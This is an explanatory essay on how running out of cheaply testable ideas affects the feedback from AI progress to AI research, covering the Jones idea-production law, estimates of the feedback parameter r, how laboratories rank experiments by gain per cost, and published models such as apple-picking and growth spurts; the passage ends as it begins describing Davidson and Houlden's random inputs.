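# How running out of cheaply testable ideas changes the feedback from AI progress to AI research

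## How AI progress feeds back into AI research

AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems. Language models write most of the code at the companies that build them, run experiments, and suggest what to try next. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the share of the company's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision grew from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. The strength of this feedback depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. One reason they may become harder to find is that researchers use up the ideas they can test cheaply, leaving only those that need large, slow experiments.

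A loop of this kind could in principle produce self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour or hardware. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the case for it in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean acceleration driven by better algorithms, training data and training methods while the stock of chips stays the same. The focus is on software because an improved system can start work on the next one almost at once, whereas better chips need years of design and factory building.

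Removing duplicated text from training data is a simple example of a software improvement. The same licence notice or news agency story appears on thousands of websites, so a model trained on raw web text trains partly on copies. To test whether removing them helps, a researcher can train two small models that differ only in whether the copies are removed, and compare how well each predicts text that neither has seen. Suppose the model trained without the copies matches the other using 80% of the computing power. Algorithmic efficiency, written S, is the computing power a given capability needed at a chosen starting date divided by the computing power it needs now. At S = 10, for example, the capability needs a tenth of the original computing power. Removing the copies would by itself raise S from its starting value of 1 to 1.25.

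Research input, R, is the amount of work people or AI systems are doing at one time to think of changes, code them and read the results. Test cost is the computing power and waiting time needed to learn whether an idea works, not counting that labour. Deduplication has a low test cost if two small models are enough to show the effect. A change that pays off only in very large training runs has a high test cost, even if someone thought of it in five minutes.

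### The Jones law of idea production

The economist Charles Jones proposed a formula in 1995 for how research turns into productivity growth, and researchers have since applied it to single technologies. For algorithmic efficiency it reads:

(dS/dt)/S = θ · R^λ · S^(−β)

The left side is the proportional growth rate of S. On the right, θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The parallel-work exponent λ determines how much faster progress gets when more research is done at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The difficulty exponent β determines how steeply proportional gains get harder as S rises, with research input held fixed. If β is 1, every doubling of S halves the growth rate. If β is 0, ideas don't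 get harder to find as S rises.

The ratio r = λ/β is the feedback parameter. When research input grows at a steady rate, r is the number of times S doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. In a field staffed by people, a growing workforce keeps S growing whether r is above or below 1, and S grows faster when r is higher.

Full automation changes this. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and a doubling of S lets those chips run twice as many equally able researchers. Then R = kS for some constant k, and putting this into the law gives

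(dS/dt)/S = θk^λ · S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β (equivalently, r > 1), the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as S rises. If the two are equal, S grows at a constant rate, and if λ is smaller, growth slows.

Whether R grows in step with S depends on what S measures, and Chan and colleagues distinguish two cases. If S measures how efficiently a trained system runs, doubling S doubles the number of automated researchers. If S measures how efficiently developers can train a system, doubling S gives them a more capable system but no extra copies. R then grows in step with S only if capability converts one for one into an effective number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

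Forethought illustrates the three outcomes with a toy model in which λ is in effect 1. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many systems, so the workforce grows from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. The outcome depends on how many papers each later doubling needs.

| r | β | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
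|---|---|---|---|
| 1.71 | 0.58 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 0.63 | 1.58 | 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. In the top row, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so the work takes three quarters as long. If this continued forever, the intervals would add up to 8 months, at which point efficiency would be infinite. No real system can do that, because some problems can't be solved until others are and chips have limited speed. The formula can therefore hold for a limited time at most.

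Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Forethought assumes an r of 0.7 and that efficiency first doubles in one month. Each later doubling then takes about 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### Historical estimates of r

Nobody has observed a fully automated research field, so the estimates come from research done by people. The simplest method applies the law to the case where S and R both grow at steady rates. The left side is then constant, so the right side must be too, and r equals the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of R.

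This shortcut can mislead badly, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found with computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production*. They studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers record the gain in playing strength from each new version. They converted those gains into equivalent savings of computing time, and measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes. Efficiency grew 55% a year and tests grew 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of about 2.4. When they fitted a version of the Jones law with random shocks to the full series of 255 data points, the estimate fell to 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

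For each of four other fields, they had only an average rate of progress over several years. They started with a very broad prior distribution for r, with a 90% interval from about 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on that one average.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (computing power for training) | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training experience) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
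| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Epoch AI, the research group behind this work, gives the chess figure the most weight in its plain-language account, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, because the chess data are the best. Epoch still considers it very plausible that r for software exceeds 1. For comparison, it gives estimates of about 0.25 to 0.32 for the whole US economy.

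Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later produced the estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on. Their central values for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so only the last excludes 1. Tadepalli (2026) reports a newer figure in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He gives most weight to the cost of running models, which bears more directly on the number of automated researchers than the cost of training models does. He divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year (in natural logarithms), by that of staff at leading laboratories, 0.86, and gets 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

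Chan and colleagues average the Ho and Whitfill estimates to λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.39. At these values, each doubling of S takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months, provided that r stays constant and nothing else slows progress. But a λ of 1.40 is odd, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. The data also leave λ very uncertain, and Erdil and colleagues give it a 90% interval of 0.29 to 6.02 in computer vision. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, the same calculation gives about 23 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on λ and β separately, which are even less certain than r.

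The intervals understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if research input and efficiency were measured accurately. The estimates in the table measure input by the number of distinct authors who published on a subject. That count omits people in neighbouring fields whose ideas carried over, and it includes people whose papers had nothing to do with efficiency. The true r is higher than the estimate if the number of omitted researchers grew more slowly than the number counted, and lower if it grew faster. Economists have long had this problem. When Erdil and colleagues re-examined a well-known data set on US productivity, they could not show statistically that its measure of research input had any effect on productivity.

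Efficiency is no easier to measure. Researchers either track the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on one benchmark, or fit a model that averages over many systems. Tadepalli notes that published rates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. The highest r in the table, for SAT solvers, rests on particularly thin evidence. It assumes that efficiency doubled every two years. The three economists inferred that rate from a one-sentence claim in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling for hardware.

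A more serious difficulty for automated research is that computing power grew quickly throughout the periods studied, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the larger experiments that new hardware allowed. Some of it consisted of scale-dependent improvements, changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which has a large advantage in big training runs and a fairly small one in little runs. With hardware fixed, r would then be lower than the historical record suggests. However, most estimates also leave out gains made after the main training run, such as those from fine-tuning and better tools around a model, which makes their values of r too low.

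Forethought estimates r at roughly 1 to 4 after allowing for the neglected gains, and at about 0.5 to 2 after also allowing for fixed hardware. The value would be towards the bottom of the second range if progress needs large experiments, and towards the top if methods that need little compute, such as better prompting, yield large gains. These estimates are judgements, not measurements. The historical record does not settle whether r would be above or below 1, and much of the answer depends on what researchers can learn from small tests.

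### One number for a whole research history

All of these estimates rely on the simplification that r is constant, at least over the range that matters. Everyone in the debate accepts that r must fall eventually, since a fixed set of chips can do only so much. Forethought argues that this limit need not be close, because developers will probably train the first fully automated researchers with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be room to do the same with less. That is a reasonable argument about how far away the limit is, but it gives little evidence about whether r stays constant before then.

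An r measured while hardware was growing may not hold once that growth stops. As hardware grew, researchers kept reaching scales of computing at which nobody had yet tried to design algorithms, and they may have found the easy ideas at each new scale. Forethought itself raises this possibility, and adds that returns might diminish much more steeply without hardware growth. If so, the measured r is an average over years in which growing hardware kept renewing the supply of easy ideas.

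The Jones law cannot represent the supply of cheaply testable ideas because S is its only record of past research, though a few recent models add other variables. Two laboratories could both reach S = 10 in different ways. The first made hundreds of small changes like deduplication, checking each on small models, and has never tried a new network design at full scale. The second made a few major changes to its network design, proving each in a large training run, and has never cleaned its data. Under the law, both grow at the same rate for the same research input. But if each gained a million automated researchers and no new chips, the second would have a long list of changes to test immediately, while most of the researchers at the first would be waiting for computing time.

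## Which ideas automated researchers test first

A laboratory with more ideas than computing time must choose which to test. If the gains add up and the budget is limited, it should rank ideas by expected gain divided by total cost and test them in that order until the money runs out. The expected gain is the gain if the idea works multiplied by the chance that it works. The total cost covers labour, the test and what the laboratory loses by waiting for the result. Gains in algorithmic efficiency do add up, at least when measured in logarithms. For example, improvements of 1% and 4% together multiply S by 1.01 × 1.04, an increase of about 5%.

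Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, in which someone packs as much value as possible into a bag that holds a limited weight. Ranking by value per unit of weight is optimal if the packer can split the items, as Hazewinkel notes in *Knapsack problem* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*. A laboratory can't usefully run a third of a test, so it may end up with money it can't spend well. The loss from ranking this way is at most the gain from the first idea on the list that no longer fits. This loss is small if each test takes a small part of the budget, but can be large if one test takes most of it.

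The order in which automated researchers test ideas matters only because chips and time are limited. Without those limits, a laboratory could test every idea whose expected gain exceeded the cost of testing it, in any order.

### How cheap labour changes the order

Suppose idea A is a set of fiddly changes to the way a company filters its training data. Researchers can test them on small models, but someone has to write the filters and read through samples of the text. Idea B is a new network design that takes only a few lines of code to implement but a large training run to test.

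| | Idea A | Idea B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 1% | 4% |
| Computing cost | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Labour | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| Total cost at $150 an hour | $7,000 | $21,500 |
| Gain per $1,000 | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| Total cost at $1.50 an hour | $1,060 | $20,015 |
| Gain per $1,000 | 0.94% | 0.20% |

At human wages, idea B ranks first. Labour makes up 86% of idea A's cost and 7% of B's, so if automation cuts the cost of labour to 1% of its former level, A's gain per dollar rises about 6.6-fold and B's only about 1.07-fold. A then ranks ahead of B.

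In this example, the order reverses once an hour of labour costs less than about $107, long before labour is almost free. Only the ratio of labour prices to computing prices matters, so a 41% rise in the price of computing at unchanged wages would have the same effect. As labour gets cheaper still, the order approaches a ranking by expected gain divided by test cost alone.

### The backlog of laborious ideas

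Human researchers have probably passed over many ideas like A, which are cheap to test but take too much work to justify the gain. Automated researchers can work through this backlog, so research returns rise at first.

The table also shows that the rise is temporary. Before automation, the laboratory's best option was B, at 0.19% per $1,000. With cheap labour it gets 0.94% from ideas like A, about five times as much. Once it has tested all of those, it goes back to ideas like B and gets 0.20%, only 7% more than before automation. Anyone who estimated the feedback parameter r while ideas like A lasted would greatly overestimate later progress. How long they last depends on how many laborious ideas people left untested.

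Some evidence suggests that labour costs hold work back. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. They estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, the company's AI model. This additional work included exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. However, the 27% is self-reported, and it is a poor measure of the number of untested research ideas because much of the rest of the additional work was documentation, testing and data dashboards.

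*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try to improve the training of a small language model, using a single chip and about five minutes per test. Over two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the training time needed to reach a fixed standard by around 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes when he tuned the same model by hand. Almost any researcher could have afforded the computing, but few would have had the patience for 700 attempts.

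### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

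Most of the five interviewees thought that the time needed to run experiments would become the main constraint. They expected small experiments to gain more than large ones, because coding takes up most of the time in a small experiment. Large runs would gain less even from perfect code, since researchers already remove most bugs at small scale. One interviewee said that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task, uses little computing power and is limited mainly by talent.

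The five disagreed widely about how much progress would speed up and how much the copies could save by running smaller experiments whenever possible. The table converts their answers about overall progress into speed-ups. For example, "Over 10 years" refers to the amount of progress that would normally take ten years.

| Researcher | Speed-up of AI progress | Speed-up of experiments from using smaller scales |
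|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times over 3 years, 2 to 2.5 over 10, 3 over 30 | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times over 5 years | more than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 20 times over 60 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times over 3 years, 2.5 to 3.3 over 10 | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 times over 3 years, 5 to 10 over 10 | 15% to 20% |

If most of the benefit came from a backlog of untested ideas, the speed-up should be largest over short periods. Only researcher 4's answers fit this pattern. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow. However, one interviewee said that returns would diminish once researchers had used the readily available advances, unless computing power grew to match. Another expected a new paradigm, comparable to the transformer, within three to ten years. The scenario isn't a clean test of the backlog explanation, because its growing supply of chips would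 keep making more ideas practical to test.

One researcher also described the opposite backlog, in which experiments were already waiting for computing time, so more labour would not help much. A laboratory can have both backlogs at once, with some experiments waiting for chips and other ideas waiting for someone to code them. Cheap labour gets ideas coded faster, which lengthens the queue for chips. The laboratory then ranks the experiments by gain per cost to decide which to run, and some of the newly coded ones will run before those already waiting.

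These answers are forecasts from March 2024. Forethought found the five interviewees through its own professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The reasons they gave are much more useful than their estimates of the size of the speed-up.

### When only the best idea counts

The ranking assumes that the laboratory can keep every gain, but sometimes it can keep only one. For example, developers normally choose one optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal settings during training, so they can't combine the gains from two rival optimisers.

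Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best order for this kind of search. He imagined a row of closed boxes, each holding a prize of unknown size. The searcher knows the odds for each box, pays a fee to open it and perhaps waits for the result. She can stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the largest prize. Weitzman gave each box a reservation price, the sure prize that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If there is no delay, the reservation price z solves

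c = E[max(0, x − z)]

where c is the fee and x is the prize. The fee equals the average amount by which the prize would beat z, counting zero when it doesn't. The searcher should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop once she has found a prize larger than every remaining reservation price.

This can put the more expensive project first even when it looks worse in every ordinary respect. In Weitzman's example, a company wants a cheaper way to make one product and will adopt at most one new process. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet a search that starts with omega is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for one that starts with alpha.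 Omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's about 56. Omega goes first because the company can skip alpha if omega succeeds, whereas omega might still save far more even after alpha's better result.

If the company could keep both savings, alpha would come first, because its expected saving is 77.5 for a cost of 15, or 5.2 per unit spent, while omega's is 48 for 20, or 2.4. The order of the two projects therefore depends on whether their gains add up. When all successes are worth the same, the two rules agree, because both favour the project with the highest chance of success per dollar. Olszewski and Weber (2015) proved in *A more general Pandora's rule?* that Weitzman's rule does not carry over in general to searches in which every prize counts. For equal prizes, though, they found that the project with the highest chance of success per dollar should still come first, even if each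 further prize adds less value than the last.

Engineers who tune machine-learning systems often choose which settings to test by gain per unit cost, even when they want only the single best setting. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method works well on many practical problems. But *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* (Astudillo and Jiang, 2021) proves that it can do arbitrarily worse than a policy that looks ahead.

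A laboratory that always runs the test with the highest expected gain per dollar can miss a larger improvement. Suppose it has $10,000 to improve one component. A $100 test has an expected gain of 0.1%, and a $10,000 test has one of 5%. The small test offers twice the gain per dollar, so the laboratory runs it and can then no longer afford the large one. It can run 99 more small tests, but their gains don't add up because only the best result counts.

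Some improvements in AI research add to each other, such as better data filters and a better optimiser, while others are alternatives, such as two optimisers. Testing ideas in order of gain per cost is therefore reasonable across components, but within one component it may be worth testing a risky, expensive candidate earlier than that order suggests.

### Preference and bias

A laboratory that tests cheap ideas first may be following the ranking, or it may be neglecting expensive ideas that rank higher. Suppose that, with labour at $1.50 an hour, idea C has an expected gain of 10% and a total cost of $9,000. It offers 1.1% per $1,000, more than A, so a laboratory following the ranking would test C before A, although C costs over eight times as much. A biased laboratory would start with A, perhaps because nobody had estimated what C was worth. If no idea like C exists, the two laboratories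 behave identically, so a long run of cheap tests doesn't prove bias.

Economists call one version of this bias the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues studied it in genetics in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024). Scientists first gathered data on human genes that were cheaper to study because laboratory mice have similar ones. Diseases with early evidence of a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases where early efforts had failed.

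In a laboratory experiment, Hoelzemann and colleagues told participants the value of one attractive project. Payoffs fell and participants made fewer breakthroughs, because more of them relied on others to explore. A company that directs all its automated researchers could avoid this by assigning some of them to explore. But it would have the same problem if it scored each researcher only on the gains that researcher found.

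### When an expensive test should come first

Running the smallest tests first is also a mistake when the result of a large one would change many later tests. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas like A, half of them changes to the optimiser and half changes to the training data. Only one of the two groups keeps its gains in large training runs, and small tests can't show which. Each idea in that group is worth 2% and the others are worth nothing, so the average is still 1%. The large run for idea B would also show which group keeps its gains.

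With $60,000 to spend and labour at $1.50 an hour, the laboratory can test 56 of the cheap ideas blindly, for an expected gain of 56 percentage points, or test B first and then 37 ideas from the right group, for an expected gain of 78. With only $30,000, blind testing is better, with an expected gain of 28 points against 22 for testing B first. Testing B first becomes the better choice at a budget of about $36,000, enough for roughly 34 cheap tests. A company that plans thousands of small tests therefore has more reason to start with an expensive one than a company that plans thirty.

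Weitzman thought it plausible that a box should be opened earlier if its contents are informative about other boxes, but he could not turn this into a simple rule. Carnehl and Schneider (2025), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, reach a related conclusion about science as a whole. In their model, studying questions more novel than short-term benefit would justify can improve the later growth of knowledge, because each discovery guides the next. Gans disputes this in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*. In his simpler version of the model, it is never best for society to expand knowledge with such a moonshot and then fill in the gap. The case for an expensive first test is therefore strongest when a laboratory can name the later tests that the result would change.

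The feedback loop is a reason to test cheaply testable ideas early. Weitzman noted that a modest, low-risk project might be worth doing first if it yields benefits while the search continues. Efficiency gains can do this because they may let the same chips support more research. It may therefore be sensible for a laboratory to postpone B even if it knows it will eventually have to test it.

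## Published models in which easy improvements run out

Once researchers have tested the most rewarding ideas, progress depends on the ideas that remain, but the Jones law doesn't represent this. Three recent models of AI research each add something that can run out: the improvements AI agents can find, the gains from the one part of a system that AI can improve, or the total room for better software. The models have different implications for the feedback parameter r, and none includes test cost directly.

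### Improvements within agents' reach

Cunningham and Shetty compare an algorithm to an apple tree, where each apple is a possible improvement. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, pick faster for the same money but can reach only the lower branches.

Let h be the share of improvements within the agents' reach. The laboratory spends x_H on people and x_A on agents, and p_H and p_A are the rates at which their work turns up improvements that nobody has found yet. The share of improvements still to be found is

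remaining = h·e^(−p_H·x_H − p_A·x_A) + (1 − h)·e^(−p_H·x_H)

The first term covers improvements that both people and agents can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. Because of the exponentials, each unit of spending yields a fixed proportion of the remaining improvements, and therefore fewer than the unit before.

Suppose h = 0.4, p_H = 1 and p_A = 5. At first, a little money finds twice as many improvements if the laboratory spends it on agents, since 0.4 × 5 = 2, against 1 for people. As the agents clear the lower branches, this advantage shrinks. The laboratory should switch to people when an extra dollar buys the same progress from either, which happens at

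x_A = (1/p_A) · ln[h(p_A − p_H) / ((1 − h)p_H)]

With these numbers, the switch comes at 0.196, when 75% of the improvements remain. If the laboratory kept paying for agents instead, the share remaining would never fall below 60%.

Agents working alone find more improvements than people working alone until each has spent about 0.44, when both have found 36% of the improvements. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, calls this budget the agent's expenditure horizon. If both budgets double to 0.88, people find 59% and agents find 40%. One run of an agent can therefore match one person's work without two runs matching the work of two people.

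Getting down to 75% with people alone would have taken 0.288 in spending, so using agents first saves 0.092. After the switch, each unit spent on people removes the same proportion of what is left as it would have without the agents, so the saving stays at 0.092 however long the project continues. It is a large share of the spending on a small project but a very small share on a large one.

Making the agents cheaper has little effect on this. If the same money bought ten times as much agent work, p_A would be 50, and the laboratory would switch to people when 61% of the improvements were left. The saving would rise to 0.42, and no price cut could raise it above 0.51. Extra copies of the same agent soon have nothing left to find, whereas under the Jones law with full automation they keep the feedback going.

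The switching point also doesn't depend on how much work people have already done, because the model assumes that people find easy and hard improvements at the same rate. However much they have found, 40% of what remains is still within the agents' reach. Earlier work by agents, however, leaves less for later agents to find. In its account of the model, METR therefore makes the testable prediction that agents' performance relative to people should fall as agents do more work on a problem, but not as people do more.

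The assumption is doubtful because people may also pick the easy improvements first. An algorithm they have worked on for years would then have few left for agents. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that real researchers can direct their attention, and are unsure whether this would change the model's implications much. METR found a curve of roughly the predicted shape when it ran agents on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, but says the apple-picking model "need not be taken literally".

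### Why r falls for agents and not for people

To connect the model to the Jones law, Cunningham and Shetty need a rule that converts the share of improvements found into efficiency. They use

S = [ln(1/remaining)]^(1/β)

where β is the difficulty exponent. The rule treats efficiency at the start as negligible, and it counts research after allowing for duplicated work. When only people do research, ln(1/remaining) is simply p_H·x_H, so S grows as the 1/β power of cumulative spending. Each doubling of spending then doubles S the same number of times, 1/β, which is the constant r of the Jones law.

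When only agents do research, remaining never falls below 1 − h, so S has an upper limit. With β = 1 and the numbers used above, that limit is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. The table gives the number of times S doubles when cumulative spending doubles, which a researcher would measure as r.

| Cumulative spending | People only | Agents only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 | 0.54 |
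| 0.4 to 0.8 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | 1 | 0.03 |

At even smaller budgets, the agents' figure is close to 1, so an agent's first few results would give nearly the same r as people's.

The column of ones is an assumption, because Cunningham and Shetty chose the conversion rule so that human research would follow the Jones law. The model therefore isn't evidence that human returns are constant, but it does show how two kinds of researcher can have the same r at the start and very different values later.

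### When agents extend their own reach

So far h has been fixed, but improvements to AI algorithms can produce better agents. Cunningham and Shetty add this in a second version of the model. They arrange improvements by height, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest that people can find. Each generation of agents finds every improvement up to its own reach, and the total found so far determines how high the next generation can reach:

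next reach = b · (total found − minimum)

Here b is the gain in reach from each further improvement, and the minimum is the number of improvements needed to build the first useful agent.

Suppose the newest agents reach 0.02 higher than the previous ones, and b is 2. The size of the next step depends on the density of improvements at that height, which is the share of all improvements found per unit of extra height. If the density is 0.8, the new agents find another 1.6% of all improvements, which lets the next generation reach 0.032 higher. That step is 1.6 times as large as the one before, so progress accelerates. If the density is 0.4, the next step is only 0.016. If the density then stays at 0.4, each further step is 0.8 times the last, and all the steps after the initial 0.02 add up to only 0.08.

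Progress therefore sustains itself only if b times the density just above the agents' current reach is greater than 1. Cunningham and Shetty also state this condition in terms of time horizons, the length of the tasks that agents can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Each doubling of the time horizon must improve agents' research enough to more than double the next generation's time horizon.

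The condition for progress to sustain itself is stricter when people have already found some of the improvements that agents can't yet reach. Under the model's equation for the total, those improvements add nothing when agents become able to reach them. If people have found half of the improvements just above the agents' reach, the density of improvements there has to be twice as high as it would if people had found none.

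A sparse stretch of the tree can thus stop the acceleration even if a dense one lies above it. People can get the agents across, because human discoveries add to the total and so raise the agents' reach. A second acceleration can then follow, after a pause whose length depends on human research. If people had already stopped doing research, the agents would stay where they were.

In the model, progress also jumps with each new generation of agents, then returns to the human pace. Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to look smoother because companies release new models often, each human discovery opens up further ones for agents, and AI also helps people do their own research. They describe the version with growing reach as a proof of concept and do not estimate b or the density.

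### A component that AI cannot improve

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "growth spurt" to mean an acceleration that later stops. A growth spurt can occur, for example, when AI improves only part of what determines overall efficiency.

Suppose that producing a model takes two processes, each of which uses 50 units of computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. After a tenfold gain, that process uses 5 units. The total has fallen from 100 to 55, so overall efficiency has risen 1.82-fold. If the process became free, the total would still be 50, and overall efficiency would have risen 2-fold. Writing S1 and S2 for the efficiency of the two processes, the formula is

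1/S = 1/S1 + 1/S2

The effect of further gains depends on how much of the remaining cost comes from the process that AI can improve. That process initially accounts for 50% of the cost, so a 1% gain in S2 raises S by 0.5%. After the tenfold gain, it accounts for 5 out of 55, or 9%, and another 1% gain in S2 raises S by only 0.09%.

For overall progress to accelerate, S2 has to speed up by more than enough to make up for its shrinking share. Suppose S2 follows the Jones law and research input grows in step with S. If w is the improvable process's share of the remaining cost, the growth rate of S rises only while

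w(1 + λ) > 1 + β

When w is 1, this is the familiar condition that λ exceeds β. With Chan and colleagues' averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, w must be above 84%. Two equal processes do not meet this condition even at the start, although r would be 1.39 if AI could improve both.

If the improvable process starts at 90% of the cost, progress accelerates only until overall efficiency has risen 1.6-fold. Growth then slows, although AI could still raise efficiency another sixfold before reaching the tenfold limit set by the other process. The numbers are only illustrative, because those values of λ and β come from whole fields of research, but they show that a fairly small fixed cost can end an acceleration early.

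The costs of generating training data and training on it add up in this way because they are separate. The effects of other improvements multiply. If better data halves the number of training steps and better code halves the time per step, training takes a quarter as long. When effects multiply, improving one component has its full effect however far ahead of the others it gets, so AI could keep raising overall efficiency by improving just that one.

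Cunningham and colleagues give a second cause of growth spurts, which is that the component AI improves may have little room left for improvement. Their example is the efficiency of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already use 50% of what the chip can do, they can improve at most twofold, whereas some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much further.

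The paper conjectures that these growth spurts are related to the resources needed to check results. AI should help most where verification takes few resources, for instance in reducing the cost of running models or getting better answers out of existing ones. It should help less with network designs, which take many resources to verify. If so, progress would speed up while AI improved the easily verified components and then stall on the others. The paper calls for data on which types of algorithm AI is improving most. Its rough calibration puts current feedback below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but it uses a simpler model that doesn't distinguish between these types.

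An appendix describes a related limit, in which an algorithm is only as useful as the computing power available for training. In the extreme case,

capability = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would stop at that point no matter how much research AI did.

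The paper also gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers may have produced algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more computing power every year. They had little reason to look for algorithms that needed far more computing power than they had, and could not have validated them. With chips fixed, they might look instead for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories do to some extent now. The past bias towards large runs is therefore weak evidence about how many improvements small runs could still provide.

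### Falling returns near the limits of software

In Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's model, r itself falls as software improves. The model, set out in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), begins when AI has fully automated AI research. It uses the scenario Forethought put to its five interviewees, with 900 times as much labour, but holds computing power constant.

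Research input combines cognitive labour L with computing power for experiments C:

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

Labour grows in proportion to S. An improvement counts as a doubling of S if it is as useful as running twice as many copies, so S covers gains in capability as well as efficiency. Substituting R into the Jones law gives r = αλ/β. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(αλ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before.

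Davidson and Houlden represent the limits of software by subtracting a fixed amount from r each time S doubles, so that r reaches zero at the limit. After half of the doublings to the limit, r is half its starting value. The table shows the result for their median values, a starting r of 1.2 and an αλ of 0.3.

| Share of the room used | r | Length of the next doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
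| 0 | 1.2 | 0.97 |
| One sixth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.6 | 1.15 |
| Three quarters | 0.3 | 1.62 |
| Nine tenths | 0.12 | 4.59 |

At these values, progress accelerates slightly for the first sixth of the way, then slows, gently for a long time and then sharply at the end. A higher starting r extends the acceleration. If r begins at 2.4, progress accelerates until software has used 58% of its room for improvement.

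The starting value of 1.2 comes from a chain of adjustments to an estimate for computer vision.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Historical estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better capabilities are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Gains made after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get access to larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
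| Software has moved closer to its limits before full automation | 1.2 |

Expensive experiments affect the estimate in the fourth and fifth rows, which together reduce r from 4 to 1.7. For the fifth, Davidson and Houlden compare two estimates of how fast efficiency in image recognition doubled. It took 9 months by a method that includes gains at new scales of hardware, and 16 months at a fixed level of capability, so they multiply r by 9/16. Both reductions apply in full from the first day. They make research less productive throughout, but they don't grow as researchers use up the ideas they can test on existing chips.

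The model draws its four inputs at random from wide ranges.

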